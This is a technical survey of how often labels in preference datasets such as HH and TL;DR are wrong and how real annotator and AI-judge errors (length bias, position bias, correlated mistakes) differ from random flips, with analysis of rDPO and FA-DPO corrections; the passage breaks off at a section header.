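If $f$ is above one half for some pairs, the labels for those pairs are wrong more often than right, and collecting more such pairs makes a correct majority less likely. Suppose that labellers get one kind of pair wrong 60% of the time. The correct labels are in the majority about 25% of the time in a sample of 11 such pairs, but only about 2% of the time in a sample of 101.

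Such pairs can exist only relative to a standard outside the annotator pool. If the reference label is the majority verdict of a large pool, a typical member can't contradict it more than half the time. If the reference is instead an expert's judgment or a checkable answer, the whole pool can be wrong. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who systematically favours answers from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3. If that annotator always chose GPT-4's answer, their error probability would be 0 when it is better and 1 when it is worse. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover this extreme, since it requires error rates below one half that don't otherwise depend on the pair.

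### The same noise rate, spread evenly or concentrated

An example shows how little the overall noise rate can reveal. Suppose that one response in every pair is indisputably better, and that in one third of the pairs it is the shorter one. A careless annotator picks the longer response without reading 60% of the time and judges correctly the rest of the time. The annotator is always right when the longer response is better but wrong 60% of the time when the shorter one is, so 20% of all labels are wrong.

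The table compares this annotator with uniform flips at 20%. Its last row applies rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct overall error rate in both cases.

| | Uniform flips, all pairs | Length habit, shorter is better (1/3 of pairs) | Length habit, longer is better (2/3 of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Labels that favour the better response | 80% | 40% | 100% |
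| Direction that the labels teach | correct | reversed | correct |
| rDPO's target for the better response | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to tell the pairs apart, DPO would rank every pair correctly under uniform flips but get one third of them wrong under the length habit.

For uniform flips, rDPO restores the target to exactly 1. For the length habit, the target in the affected pairs is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1/3, which favours the longer, worse response even more strongly than the raw labels did. In the other pairs the target is (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 4/3, which is not a probability. No prediction can match it, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and its gradient never approaches zero. The targets still average to the correct value of 1 over the dataset, but the target for every individual pair is wrong.

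Choosing a different rate would not help. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the corrected target is on the same side of 50% as the observed probability, so a correction with one rate for all pairs cannot turn a reversed preference around. The bounded part of ROPO's loss, which held up so well in theory under uniform flips, does worse than DPO here in one respect. DPO would learn a 40% chance that the better response wins, and the bounded loss would push this to 0. (ROPO's filter might or might not remove the wrong labels.)

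The example also limits a remark by Im and Li, who expect their theorem to hold when each example has its own flip probability, with the average replacing the single rate. Both columns of errors in the table average 20%, but only the uniform errors leave every direction unchanged. The proof assumes flips are independent of where an example lies in the model's representation, and a habit of judging by length violates that assumption if the representation reflects length.

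### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

A developer who knew each pair's flip probability could reverse the equation even when that probability is above one half. In the affected third of the example, (0.4 − 0.6)/(1 − 1.2) gives 1, the right answer. Xu and colleagues use this idea in their method, FA-DPO, which estimates $f$ for each pair from the responses' lengths, the probabilities the language model gives them, and the difference between their scores. A pair with an estimated $f$ of one half has no influence on training. Above one half, the gradient reverses, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

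The labels alone do not determine $f$. If the better response wins 40% of the time, labellers may always prefer it but have 60% of their labels flipped, or they may really prefer it only 40% of the time and make no errors. Both explanations fit equally well, even with unlimited data, so a method needs additional assumptions to choose between them. For FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates of $f$ converge quickly, on the condition that the language model already correctly predicts the clean preferences that training is supposed to find.

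FA-DPO's features also miss the error in the example, because they include the average length of the two responses and the size of the length difference, but not which response is longer. Xu and colleagues chose these features so that the estimate wouldn't depend on the order of the responses. The method can learn that errors are more common when lengths differ a lot, but it has no direct way to learn that they favour the longer response, because pairs with the same features get the same estimate of $f$ whether the label favours the longer response or the shorter one.

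## How often are labels in public preference datasets wrong?

Most published estimates of the share of wrong labels in preference datasets fall between 20 and 40%. Few of these estimates come from checking labels against a more reliable reference. Most are rates of disagreement between two annotators, or between annotators and either researchers or a model. A disagreement rate puts some limits on the error rate, but calculating the error rate from it requires assumptions that rarely hold.

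### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

The usual source of the range is a table by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. The paper is mainly about experiments with added errors, but it opens with error rates collected from earlier work. It counts a preference as noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, and gives the preferences of domain experts as an example of ground truth. The table groups the rates by the kind of labeller:

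| Labeller | Dataset | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (test questions for chatbots) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a website) | 22–36% |
| AI judges | TL;DR | 22% |
| AI judges | HH | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | just over 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | SHP (answers on Reddit) | 26% |
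| Reward models | WebGPT (answers with web sources) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Each entry is 100% minus an agreement rate. For the first row, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that two people agreed on 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when a tie counted as a third verdict. The entries are therefore 19% and 37%. Neither number shows which person was wrong, and the higher one includes cases in which one person saw a tie and the other a slight difference.

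The second row comes from the same study, where GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% and 66% of comparisons. The table appears to show that GPT-4 labels more accurately than people, even though GPT-4 is judged against people's votes.

The remaining rows count disagreements between a model and a human label. The 22% for TL;DR is the share of pairs on which an AI judge disagreed with the dataset's human labels, not the share of labels that are wrong. It is consistent with perfect labels and a judge that was wrong on 22% of pairs, with a perfect judge and 22% of labels wrong, and with many cases in between.

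Later papers have dropped these distinctions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. It cites four of the papers used for the table, but the table's figures from those four are mostly reward models' test errors. A reward model can fail on a fifth of its test pairs because the labels are wrong, but also because the model is mediocre.

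### From disagreement to error

Some datasets' makers have published agreement rates between people. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, quote two of them. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled HH about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. (The OpenAI figure is for the labellers of its InstructGPT models, whose preference data is not public.)

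Suppose for now that every pair has one correct label. Whenever two labellers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If $A$ is the agreement rate and $b$ is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, the average of their two error rates is therefore

$$e = \frac{1-A}{2} + b$$

With 63% agreement, the average error rate is at least 18.5%, however the errors arise. Going further requires a value for $b$. The standard assumption is that both labellers err at the same rate and independently of each other, so that $b = e^2$. Then

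$$A = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For 63% agreement, this gives an error rate of 24.5%, which is the 18.5% above plus the 6% of pairs that both get wrong. For 72.6% agreement, it gives about 16%.

These figures are too low because real annotators share habits. Two annotators who both like long answers will often mislabel the same pairs, and those errors don't show up as disagreement. If they were both wrong on the same 12% of pairs instead of 6%, they would still agree 63% of the time, but their average error rate would be 30.5%.

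The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful for HH, because the comparison is between researchers and crowd workers. Only the crowd workers' errors are in the dataset. If the two groups err independently at rates $a$ and $h$, they disagree on a share $a + h - 2ah$ of pairs, which is the same formula as for random flips on top of existing errors. If the researchers are wrong on 10% of pairs, the crowd workers are wrong on 34%. If the researchers are never wrong, the crowd workers are wrong on 37%.

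But researchers aren't clearly better labellers. In the TL;DR comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI in 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Taken at face value, the formulas give an error rate of 16% for the researchers and 10% for the labellers. The difference is within the margins of error, so it doesn't show that the labellers were better, but it is a reason not to treat an expert's judgement of a summary as the truth.

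Differences of taste push the estimate in the other direction. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who either considers a pair carefully or guesses. Careful annotators can still differ, because each reports a preference drawn at random from those in the population. A guess is a coin toss, so half of all guesses contradict what the annotator would have chosen with care. The table shows three situations that all produce 63% agreement between two such annotators:

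| Agreement if both were careful | Share of pairs guessed | Labels that contradict the annotator's own careful choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 24.5% |
| 75% | 28% | 14% |
| 63% | 0% | 0% |

The usual conversion corresponds to the first row, in which annotators label half of the pairs at random. That seems like a lot for paid workers whose labels went on to train useful models. In the last row, annotators make no mistakes. Distinguishing between these situations requires looking at the disputed pairs, not just the agreement rate. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed most of them to taste or vague prompts, which suggests that the first row is too pessimistic, at least for those two datasets.

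### The claim that a quarter of HH is wrong

HH has about 161,000 training pairs. Crowd workers talked to a chatbot and chose the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate part of the dataset, the less harmful one. Im and Li write that labels in popular datasets such as HH contain more than 25% noise, citing the paper by Wang and colleagues and an analysis by Yeh and colleagues. The two analyses reach similar numbers by different methods, and neither number is a count of wrong labels.

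Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they subtracted the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the labelled loser higher even though they had been trained on these labels. Wang and colleagues describe these labels as possibly incorrect.

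As a check, GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average score difference and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For averages near zero, agreement was 54.4%, little better than chance. So the score difference helps predict which labels another judge would dispute. But zero is a poor cutoff between right and wrong labels, because GPT-4 presumably agrees with about half of the labels just below it.

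Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, got almost the same number but interpreted it differently. They found that an existing reward model, trained on HH and three other datasets, ranked 26% of the HH pairs against their labels. They took the human labels as correct, so they counted these cases as failures of the reward model, which they call "alignment resistance". Their figures also imply that GPT-4 agreed with the human label on about 38% of these pairs and 82% of the others. At most about 16% of the HH labels therefore conflict with both the reward model and GPT-4.

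Even this 16% could overstate the errors, because the two models may share a taste that differs from the crowd workers', as Revel and colleagues suggest. It could also understate them, because the reward model may have accepted some wrong labels.

A model trained on a dataset can rank a pair against its label even when the annotator made no mistake. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pair may lack any strong feature that the model has learned to reward, or that its label may conflict with a stronger pattern in the rest of the data. Such a conflict can come from an isolated slip, but also from a correct label that goes against a widespread bad labeling habit.

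The careless annotator from the previous section shows how badly this can fail. That annotator made errors only on the third of pairs in which the shorter response was better, favouring the longer one in 60% of them. A flexible model with enough data would learn to prefer the longer response on those pairs, and would disagree with the other 40% of their labels, or 13% of the dataset. It would therefore flag only correct labels and miss all the wrong ones. Memorization can also hide errors, because a model that has memorized its training labels agrees with all of them.

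Using models that were not trained on the dataset avoids memorization and some of the circularity. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had eight high-scoring public reward models vote on each HH label:

| Reward models that supported the label | Helpful part | Harmless part | All of HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
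| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to 25.8%, the share of labels that at least five of the eight models opposed. This is the second source of the 25% claim. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair where no model supported the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The reply labelled as better suggests asking the dog, while the other suggests a dog bed and toys. Labels with one to three votes are less clearly wrong. In one such pair, a user asks for the smallest breed of dog. One reply admits to not knowing and the other asks which type of dog the user means, so neither helps much.

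The committee makes mistakes too. If its majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels, then 25.8% disagreement implies that about 20% of the labels are wrong. If the majority is wrong on 15% of pairs, the estimated share of wrong labels falls to about 15%. The eight models may also share biases, since developers typically train such models on similar data. That data includes UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge.

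Yeh and colleagues then had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of errors in HH. The members could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. A majority of the three preferred the response labelled as worse in 25% of the pairs and found both responses bad in another 25%.

This 25% is not an estimate for the whole dataset either, because the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of the four vote groups. Pairs with no support from the committee made up a quarter of the sample but only 7% of HH. The share of reversed verdicts fell steadily from the group with no support to the group with full support, so weighting the groups by their true sizes would put the reversed share of the dataset between 7% and 25%, before allowing for the small sample. The lower end would apply if nearly all the reversals were in the group with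 no support.

Outright mistakes are probably less common than reversals. The researchers studied the unreliable labels in the group with no support and attributed 64% of them to mislabelling. They attributed the rest to causes such as subjective questions or two bad responses. Even if 64% of the entire group were mislabelled, that would be only 4.6% of HH. The other groups must also contain some mistakes, but at a lower rate.

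A majority of the committee's reward models disagreed with 39% of the labels in the harmless part of the dataset, compared with 21% in the helpful part. But the relabellers often found both responses in the harmless part bad, for example when both gave usable advice on cheating in an exam. Such pairs have no right answer, and the original workers and the reward models had to choose one response anyway. Disagreement on these pairs therefore doesn't show that either choice was an error, although the label is still of little use for training.

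### Figures for each dataset

The table below gives the main figures for six datasets. All are disagreement rates, so they are comparable only between datasets with similar entries in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Rate | What disagreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 37% | crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic, quoted by Wang and colleagues |
| HH | about 25% | labels and ten reward models trained on them | Wang and colleagues |
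| HH | 26% | labels and a reward model trained partly on them | Revel and colleagues |
| HH | 26% | labels and most of eight outside reward models | Yeh and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 23% | labellers and OpenAI's researchers | Stiennon and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 22% | labels and an AI judge | Gao and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 21–27% | labels and reward models | Gao and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 23% | an AI judge's labels and an independent reward model | Cho and colleagues |
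| HelpSteer2 | 24% of pairs | any of three to five annotators | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 39% of pairs | any of four annotators | Zhang and colleagues |
| ShopRanker | 4% | an AI panel's labels and another AI model | *ZooWork-ShopRanker* |

The rates for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref count pairs on which anyone in a group dissented, so they look worse than rates for two labellers. If four annotators each erred independently on 12% of pairs, at least one of them would dissent on about 40% of pairs. MultiPref's 39% would then correspond to about half the error rate that the same reasoning gives for HH's 37%. (Zhang and colleagues also left out near-ties, which makes the comparison rougher still.)

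What it means when a committee of reward models opposes a label depends on the dataset. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels were opposed by a majority of six outside reward models. Many of these pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the opposed labels were correct. A committee can therefore be good at finding pairs that are bad for training even if it often misjudges which labels are reversed.

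Yeh and Li also tested methods for cleaning PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 81,000 pairs that humans and AI systems labelled together. They measured how well models performed after training on the cleaned data, but did not report an error rate for this or any other dataset. They say this is because preference labels have no ground truth, so nobody can count how many errors a cleaning method finds or how many good labels it wrongly flags.

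The low rate for ShopRanker, a recent dataset of shopping searches, needs the most caution. In *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a panel of AI models from three families chose which of two products better suited a search. Claude Opus 5, a model from a fourth family, then judged 45 of the pairs without seeing the labels and agreed with the panel on 43. One of the two disagreements was over whether a red silk or a tartan scarf better suited the search "christmas scarf". With so few pairs, the 95% interval for agreement is 85% to 99%, and the paper calls the result a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy. AI models from different companies may well agree with each other more than with shoppers.

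Outside language, researchers can sometimes compute a reference to check labels against. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined people's choices between recordings of a simulated robot hand performing a task with a defined reward. The human labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another, which the paper treats as an exceptionally high level of noise. But random choices would contradict it in about 50% of pairs, so carelessness alone can't explain 60%. The annotators were perhaps judging something other than the reward, such as how natural the movement looked. Even an exact reference can identify wrong labels only if it measures what the annotators were asked to judge.

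### What a direct estimate would take

Estimating a noise rate is statistically easy once there is a trusted reference to check labels against. If about a quarter of a dataset's labels are wrong, checking 300 random pairs gives the rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) develops a more elaborate version of such an audit and tries it on CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small images labeled by human annotators. Each image also has a clean reference label, which the procedure reveals only for the images it audits. The procedure first sorts the images into 40 groups by label and by whether two additional annotators support that label. As it audits more images, it narrows the range that contains the dataset's error rate.

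Much of this would carry over to preference data. An auditor could group pairs by the votes of a reward-model committee, as in the relabelling of HH, and weight each group by its share of the dataset. The difficult part is deciding which label is correct. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, but for a preference pair the auditors would first have to decide whose preference counts. They would then have to allow a verdict of "no difference" so that ties and matters of taste aren't counted as errors.

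## In what ways do real labelling errors differ from random flips?

Human annotators' and AI judges' errors cluster on close comparisons, and many favour longer or more confident answers. AI judges also tend to get the same pairs wrong, so adding judges removes fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. Some human error does look random, especially when one person judges the same pair twice.

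### People who contradict themselves

Researchers can look for errors without deciding whose preferences are right by checking whether each annotator rates similar items consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used a model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

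By this standard, 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both figures are rough. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points for PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of the cases differing by less than 15. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. In the three pairs with equivalent meaning, where this problem does not arise, 29% of the cases differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

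In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person had scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers attributed 57% of these cases to people having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot.

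These are ratings of single items, not choices between two responses, but some datasets derive their preference labels from ratings. Suppose that random shifts in the gap between two ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. An annotator would then reverse the order of two responses about 25% of the time if the true gap were 10 points, and about 2% of the time if it were 30 points. Unstable ratings therefore produce errors that become less frequent as the margin between the responses grows.

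The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Careless clicking could account for part of the gap, because random clicks average 50 and so pull down the ratings of clearly harmful prompts. Either way, the errors did not cancel out. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selecting annotators by these traits.

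### Close calls

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices between two responses. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better, and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

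The difference is in the direction that margin-dependent errors would produce, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance. Some of the changes may also have been switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. Since the same people made both sets of choices, differences in taste between annotators can't explain the changes.

Two other studies support the pattern less directly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, and substantially more when the researchers kept only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the two responses, and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between them at least twice. Both studies measured disagreement, which isn't the same as error, but one would expect annotators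 to go back and forth when the responses are close.

### Length, confidence and expertise

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far length influences experts' judgements. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 67% of the time. The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs.

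Their estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, so half of the change between the two versions measures the effect of length. By this estimate, length was associated with about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance, which would be 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50% in the overall result. The researchers warn that this need not be bias, because good legal work often covers more exceptions and details. Lengthening a weak memo may also improve it.

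Medical expertise doesn't remove the influence of presentation either. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. When the researchers tried to predict the clinicians' choices, length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clinicians have good reasons to value clear and complete answers, so this result doesn't measure error. A label is more clearly a problem if it is supposed to record safety but favours the answer that the same clinician scored as less safe. The researchers reversed labels that favoured the less safe answer when they built a safety-adjusted ranking of models.

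Confident wording can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' error reports with those of experts on answers that models had been instructed to write more or less assertively. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The annotators judged one answer at a time, so the study doesn't show how many pairwise labels would change. But if annotators comparing two answers overlook errors in the more assertive one, their labelling mistakes will favour confident answers. The experts were better at finding factual errors, so expertise presumably helps with such mistakes, even if it doesn't stop people from liking a longer answer.

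Length may matter less in ordinary chat data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen responses in a human preference dataset were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, and that sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own. A small average difference can hide a strong length preference in some annotators, but it is evidence that human labels do not mostly reflect length.

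Annotators also differ in how they use the response options. In the expert aesthetic comparisons for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individuals chose option A in 53% to 70% of comparisons and called a tie in 0% to 26%. Their use of ties may explain most of the variation in how often they chose A. If everyone favoured A in 70% of the comparisons they didn't call a tie, someone who never called a tie would choose A 70% of the time, and someone who called a tie 26% of the time would choose it 52% of the time. Dropping ties from the dataset would then leave fewer labels from the second person, and probably fewer labels on close pairs. The remaining dataset would under-represent that person's taste even though no labels were reversed.

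### What AI judges favour

AI judges share some of these habits and have others that people seem to lack. One is position bias, a tendency to choose the first (or second) response in the prompt. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such tendency in its human annotators. By contrast, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, and all nine favoured the first response even though the prompt told them not to.

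The harm from position bias depends on how the developer orders the responses. If the order is random, the bias favours the better response as often as the worse one. The resulting errors have no consistent connection with content, although they probably fall mostly on close pairs, where a slight bias is enough to change the verdict. If responses from one system always come first, the bias systematically favours that system. A developer can reduce the problem by asking for a verdict in both orders, which doubles the amount of labelling.

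Length bias is harder to remove because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their lengths. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality with two tests. In the first, judges compared an answer with an expanded version that was no better. Three models, Pro, Llama and Flash, favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores of +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24 (zero means no preference), while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones, at −0.12. In the second, judges compared a complete answer with a shortened one, so the longer answer was better. All four models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize completeness. Length bias is therefore common but not universal, and a dataset's errors may depend on which model labelled it.

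A length habit has the most effect on close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, suppose that a judge treats extra length as worth $b$ points of score. If the longer response has a true lead of $\Delta$ (negative if it is worse), the judge chooses it with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta + b)$$

With $b = 1$, a shorter response that is better by 3 points wins 88% of the time. But if it is better by only 0.5, it wins 38% of the time, compared with 62% if the judge did not favour longer responses, so most labels for such pairs are wrong. When the longer response is better by 0.5, the habit helps, and the judge errs on only 18% of pairs.

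*AudioJudge* (2025) found this kind of bias in models that judge spoken answers. Among pairs that people had rated as equal, every model significantly favoured the longer recording. These pairs made up only about 20% of the data, and the models' ranking of whole systems stayed close to the human ranking. The bias is therefore less of a concern for ranking systems than for producing training labels, since a model trained on these pairs can learn to prefer longer recordings.

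AI judges can also favour features missing from standard lists of biases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that AI judges chose answers that used personal information about the user substantially more often than users did. On 291 pairs where users had a clear preference, a directly prompted judge predicted their choice only 59.6% of the time. Presumably, an answer that mentions the user's job or hobbies looks helpful to an outside judge, while the user may find it irrelevant or intrusive.

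Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output too highly. Developers often try to avoid it by using a different model as the judge, but this may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. These errors can occur even if the judge doesn't recognize or like its own style.

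The same judge can also label one dataset well and another poorly. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to relabel three datasets. It matched 90% of the original labels in Nectar, 71% in UltraFeedback and 47% in HH. Errors in the original labels must account for some of the differences, but a method that assumes one flip rate for a mixture of these datasets would be far off for at least one of them.

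### Why nine judges may be worth two

A majority vote can remove many errors if judges make mistakes independently. Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions. In the first set, whose questions usually have ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. In the second set, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

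In a preference pair there is only one wrong label, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. Studies of preference judges therefore measure how often judges err on the same pairs, using the correlation between their errors. This is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent votes is

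$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula compares the variance of the panel's average error with the variance it would have if the judges were independent. A panel of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent votes.

Suppose that each of nine judges is wrong on 20% of pairs. If they err independently, the majority is wrong on only 2%. Suppose instead that all nine copy the same verdict on a randomly chosen 40% of pairs and judge the rest independently. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.4, so the nine votes are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. The majority is now wrong on about 9% of pairs. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring this below 8%, because they all copy a wrong verdict on 8% of pairs.

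Kohli's measurements are close to this example. The nine judges came from seven model families and labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In two of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

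Shared difficulty explained only a small part of this shortfall. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were sentences wrongly labelled as contradictions, so the models all seem to apply a broader definition of contradiction than people do. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On the RewardBench preference pairs, the panel was 92.7% accurate, but the nine judges were again worth only about two votes.

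Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among weaker models. They used five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each and counted these as ten judges. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2, the average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. They were worth 3.4 on UltraFeedback and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

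Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56, so their three votes contained only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker judges to a larger frontier panel doubled this effective number of votes to 3.8, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three frontier judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

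Wrong reference labels could exaggerate these correlations, particularly for accurate judges. Suppose that two judges err independently on 5% of pairs, and that 5% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually contradict a wrong reference label, and the study will count this as a shared mistake. The measured correlation would be 0.45, even though the judges' real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding up to 10% random flips to the reference labels hardly changed their result, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because AI models supplied some of its reference labels. Wrong reference labels could also help to explain why Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among accurate models. Kohli's inference datasets are less exposed to this problem,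 since 100 people labelled each item, so the case for strongly shared errors doesn't depend on the frontier figures.

An average correlation can also hide mistakes that only a few judges share, which Hossain and colleagues distinguish from mistakes that most judges share. If three of ten judges tend to make the same mistakes, they form only three of the 45 pairs of judges. The average correlation can then stay low, or even fall, while majority votes become less reliable.

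Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a classifier-like judge that gives probabilities for a fixed set of grades and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models repeated its wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human graders disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several people had graded, so some of these "errors" may be disputes about the right grade. Still, a second judge's confident agreement would have been poor evidence that the first was right on these items.

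These results matter for preference datasets in which a panel chooses the label, and for attempts to find wrong labels by voting. If the errors of the eight reward models that voted on HH had a correlation of 0.4, their votes together would carry about as much information as two independent votes.

### Faults in processing

Labels can also go wrong after the labeller has finished. Suppose an AI judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and a faulty script reads only the first digit. It turns every 10 into a 1, so a response with a perfect score loses to any response scored from 2 to 9. If such pairs make up 8% of the dataset, the overall noise rate is 8%, but the flip probability is 100% for those pairs and zero for all others. Collecting more scores wouldn't help, because the script would corrupt them in the same way.

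Ordinary processing decisions can have milder effects of the same kind. Rao and Callison-Burch averaged human grades for learners' essays and rounded halves up, which raised the 47% of averages that fell exactly halfway between two grades. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier-like judge, appeared to grade 0.46 levels too low against the rounded labels and 0.23 too low against the unrounded averages. If they had rounded halves down, it would have appeared almost perfectly calibrated. Rounding like this affects only essays whose graders disagreed. It would not reverse a preference between two essays, but it could create false ties or enlarge small differences.

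### Where errors do look random

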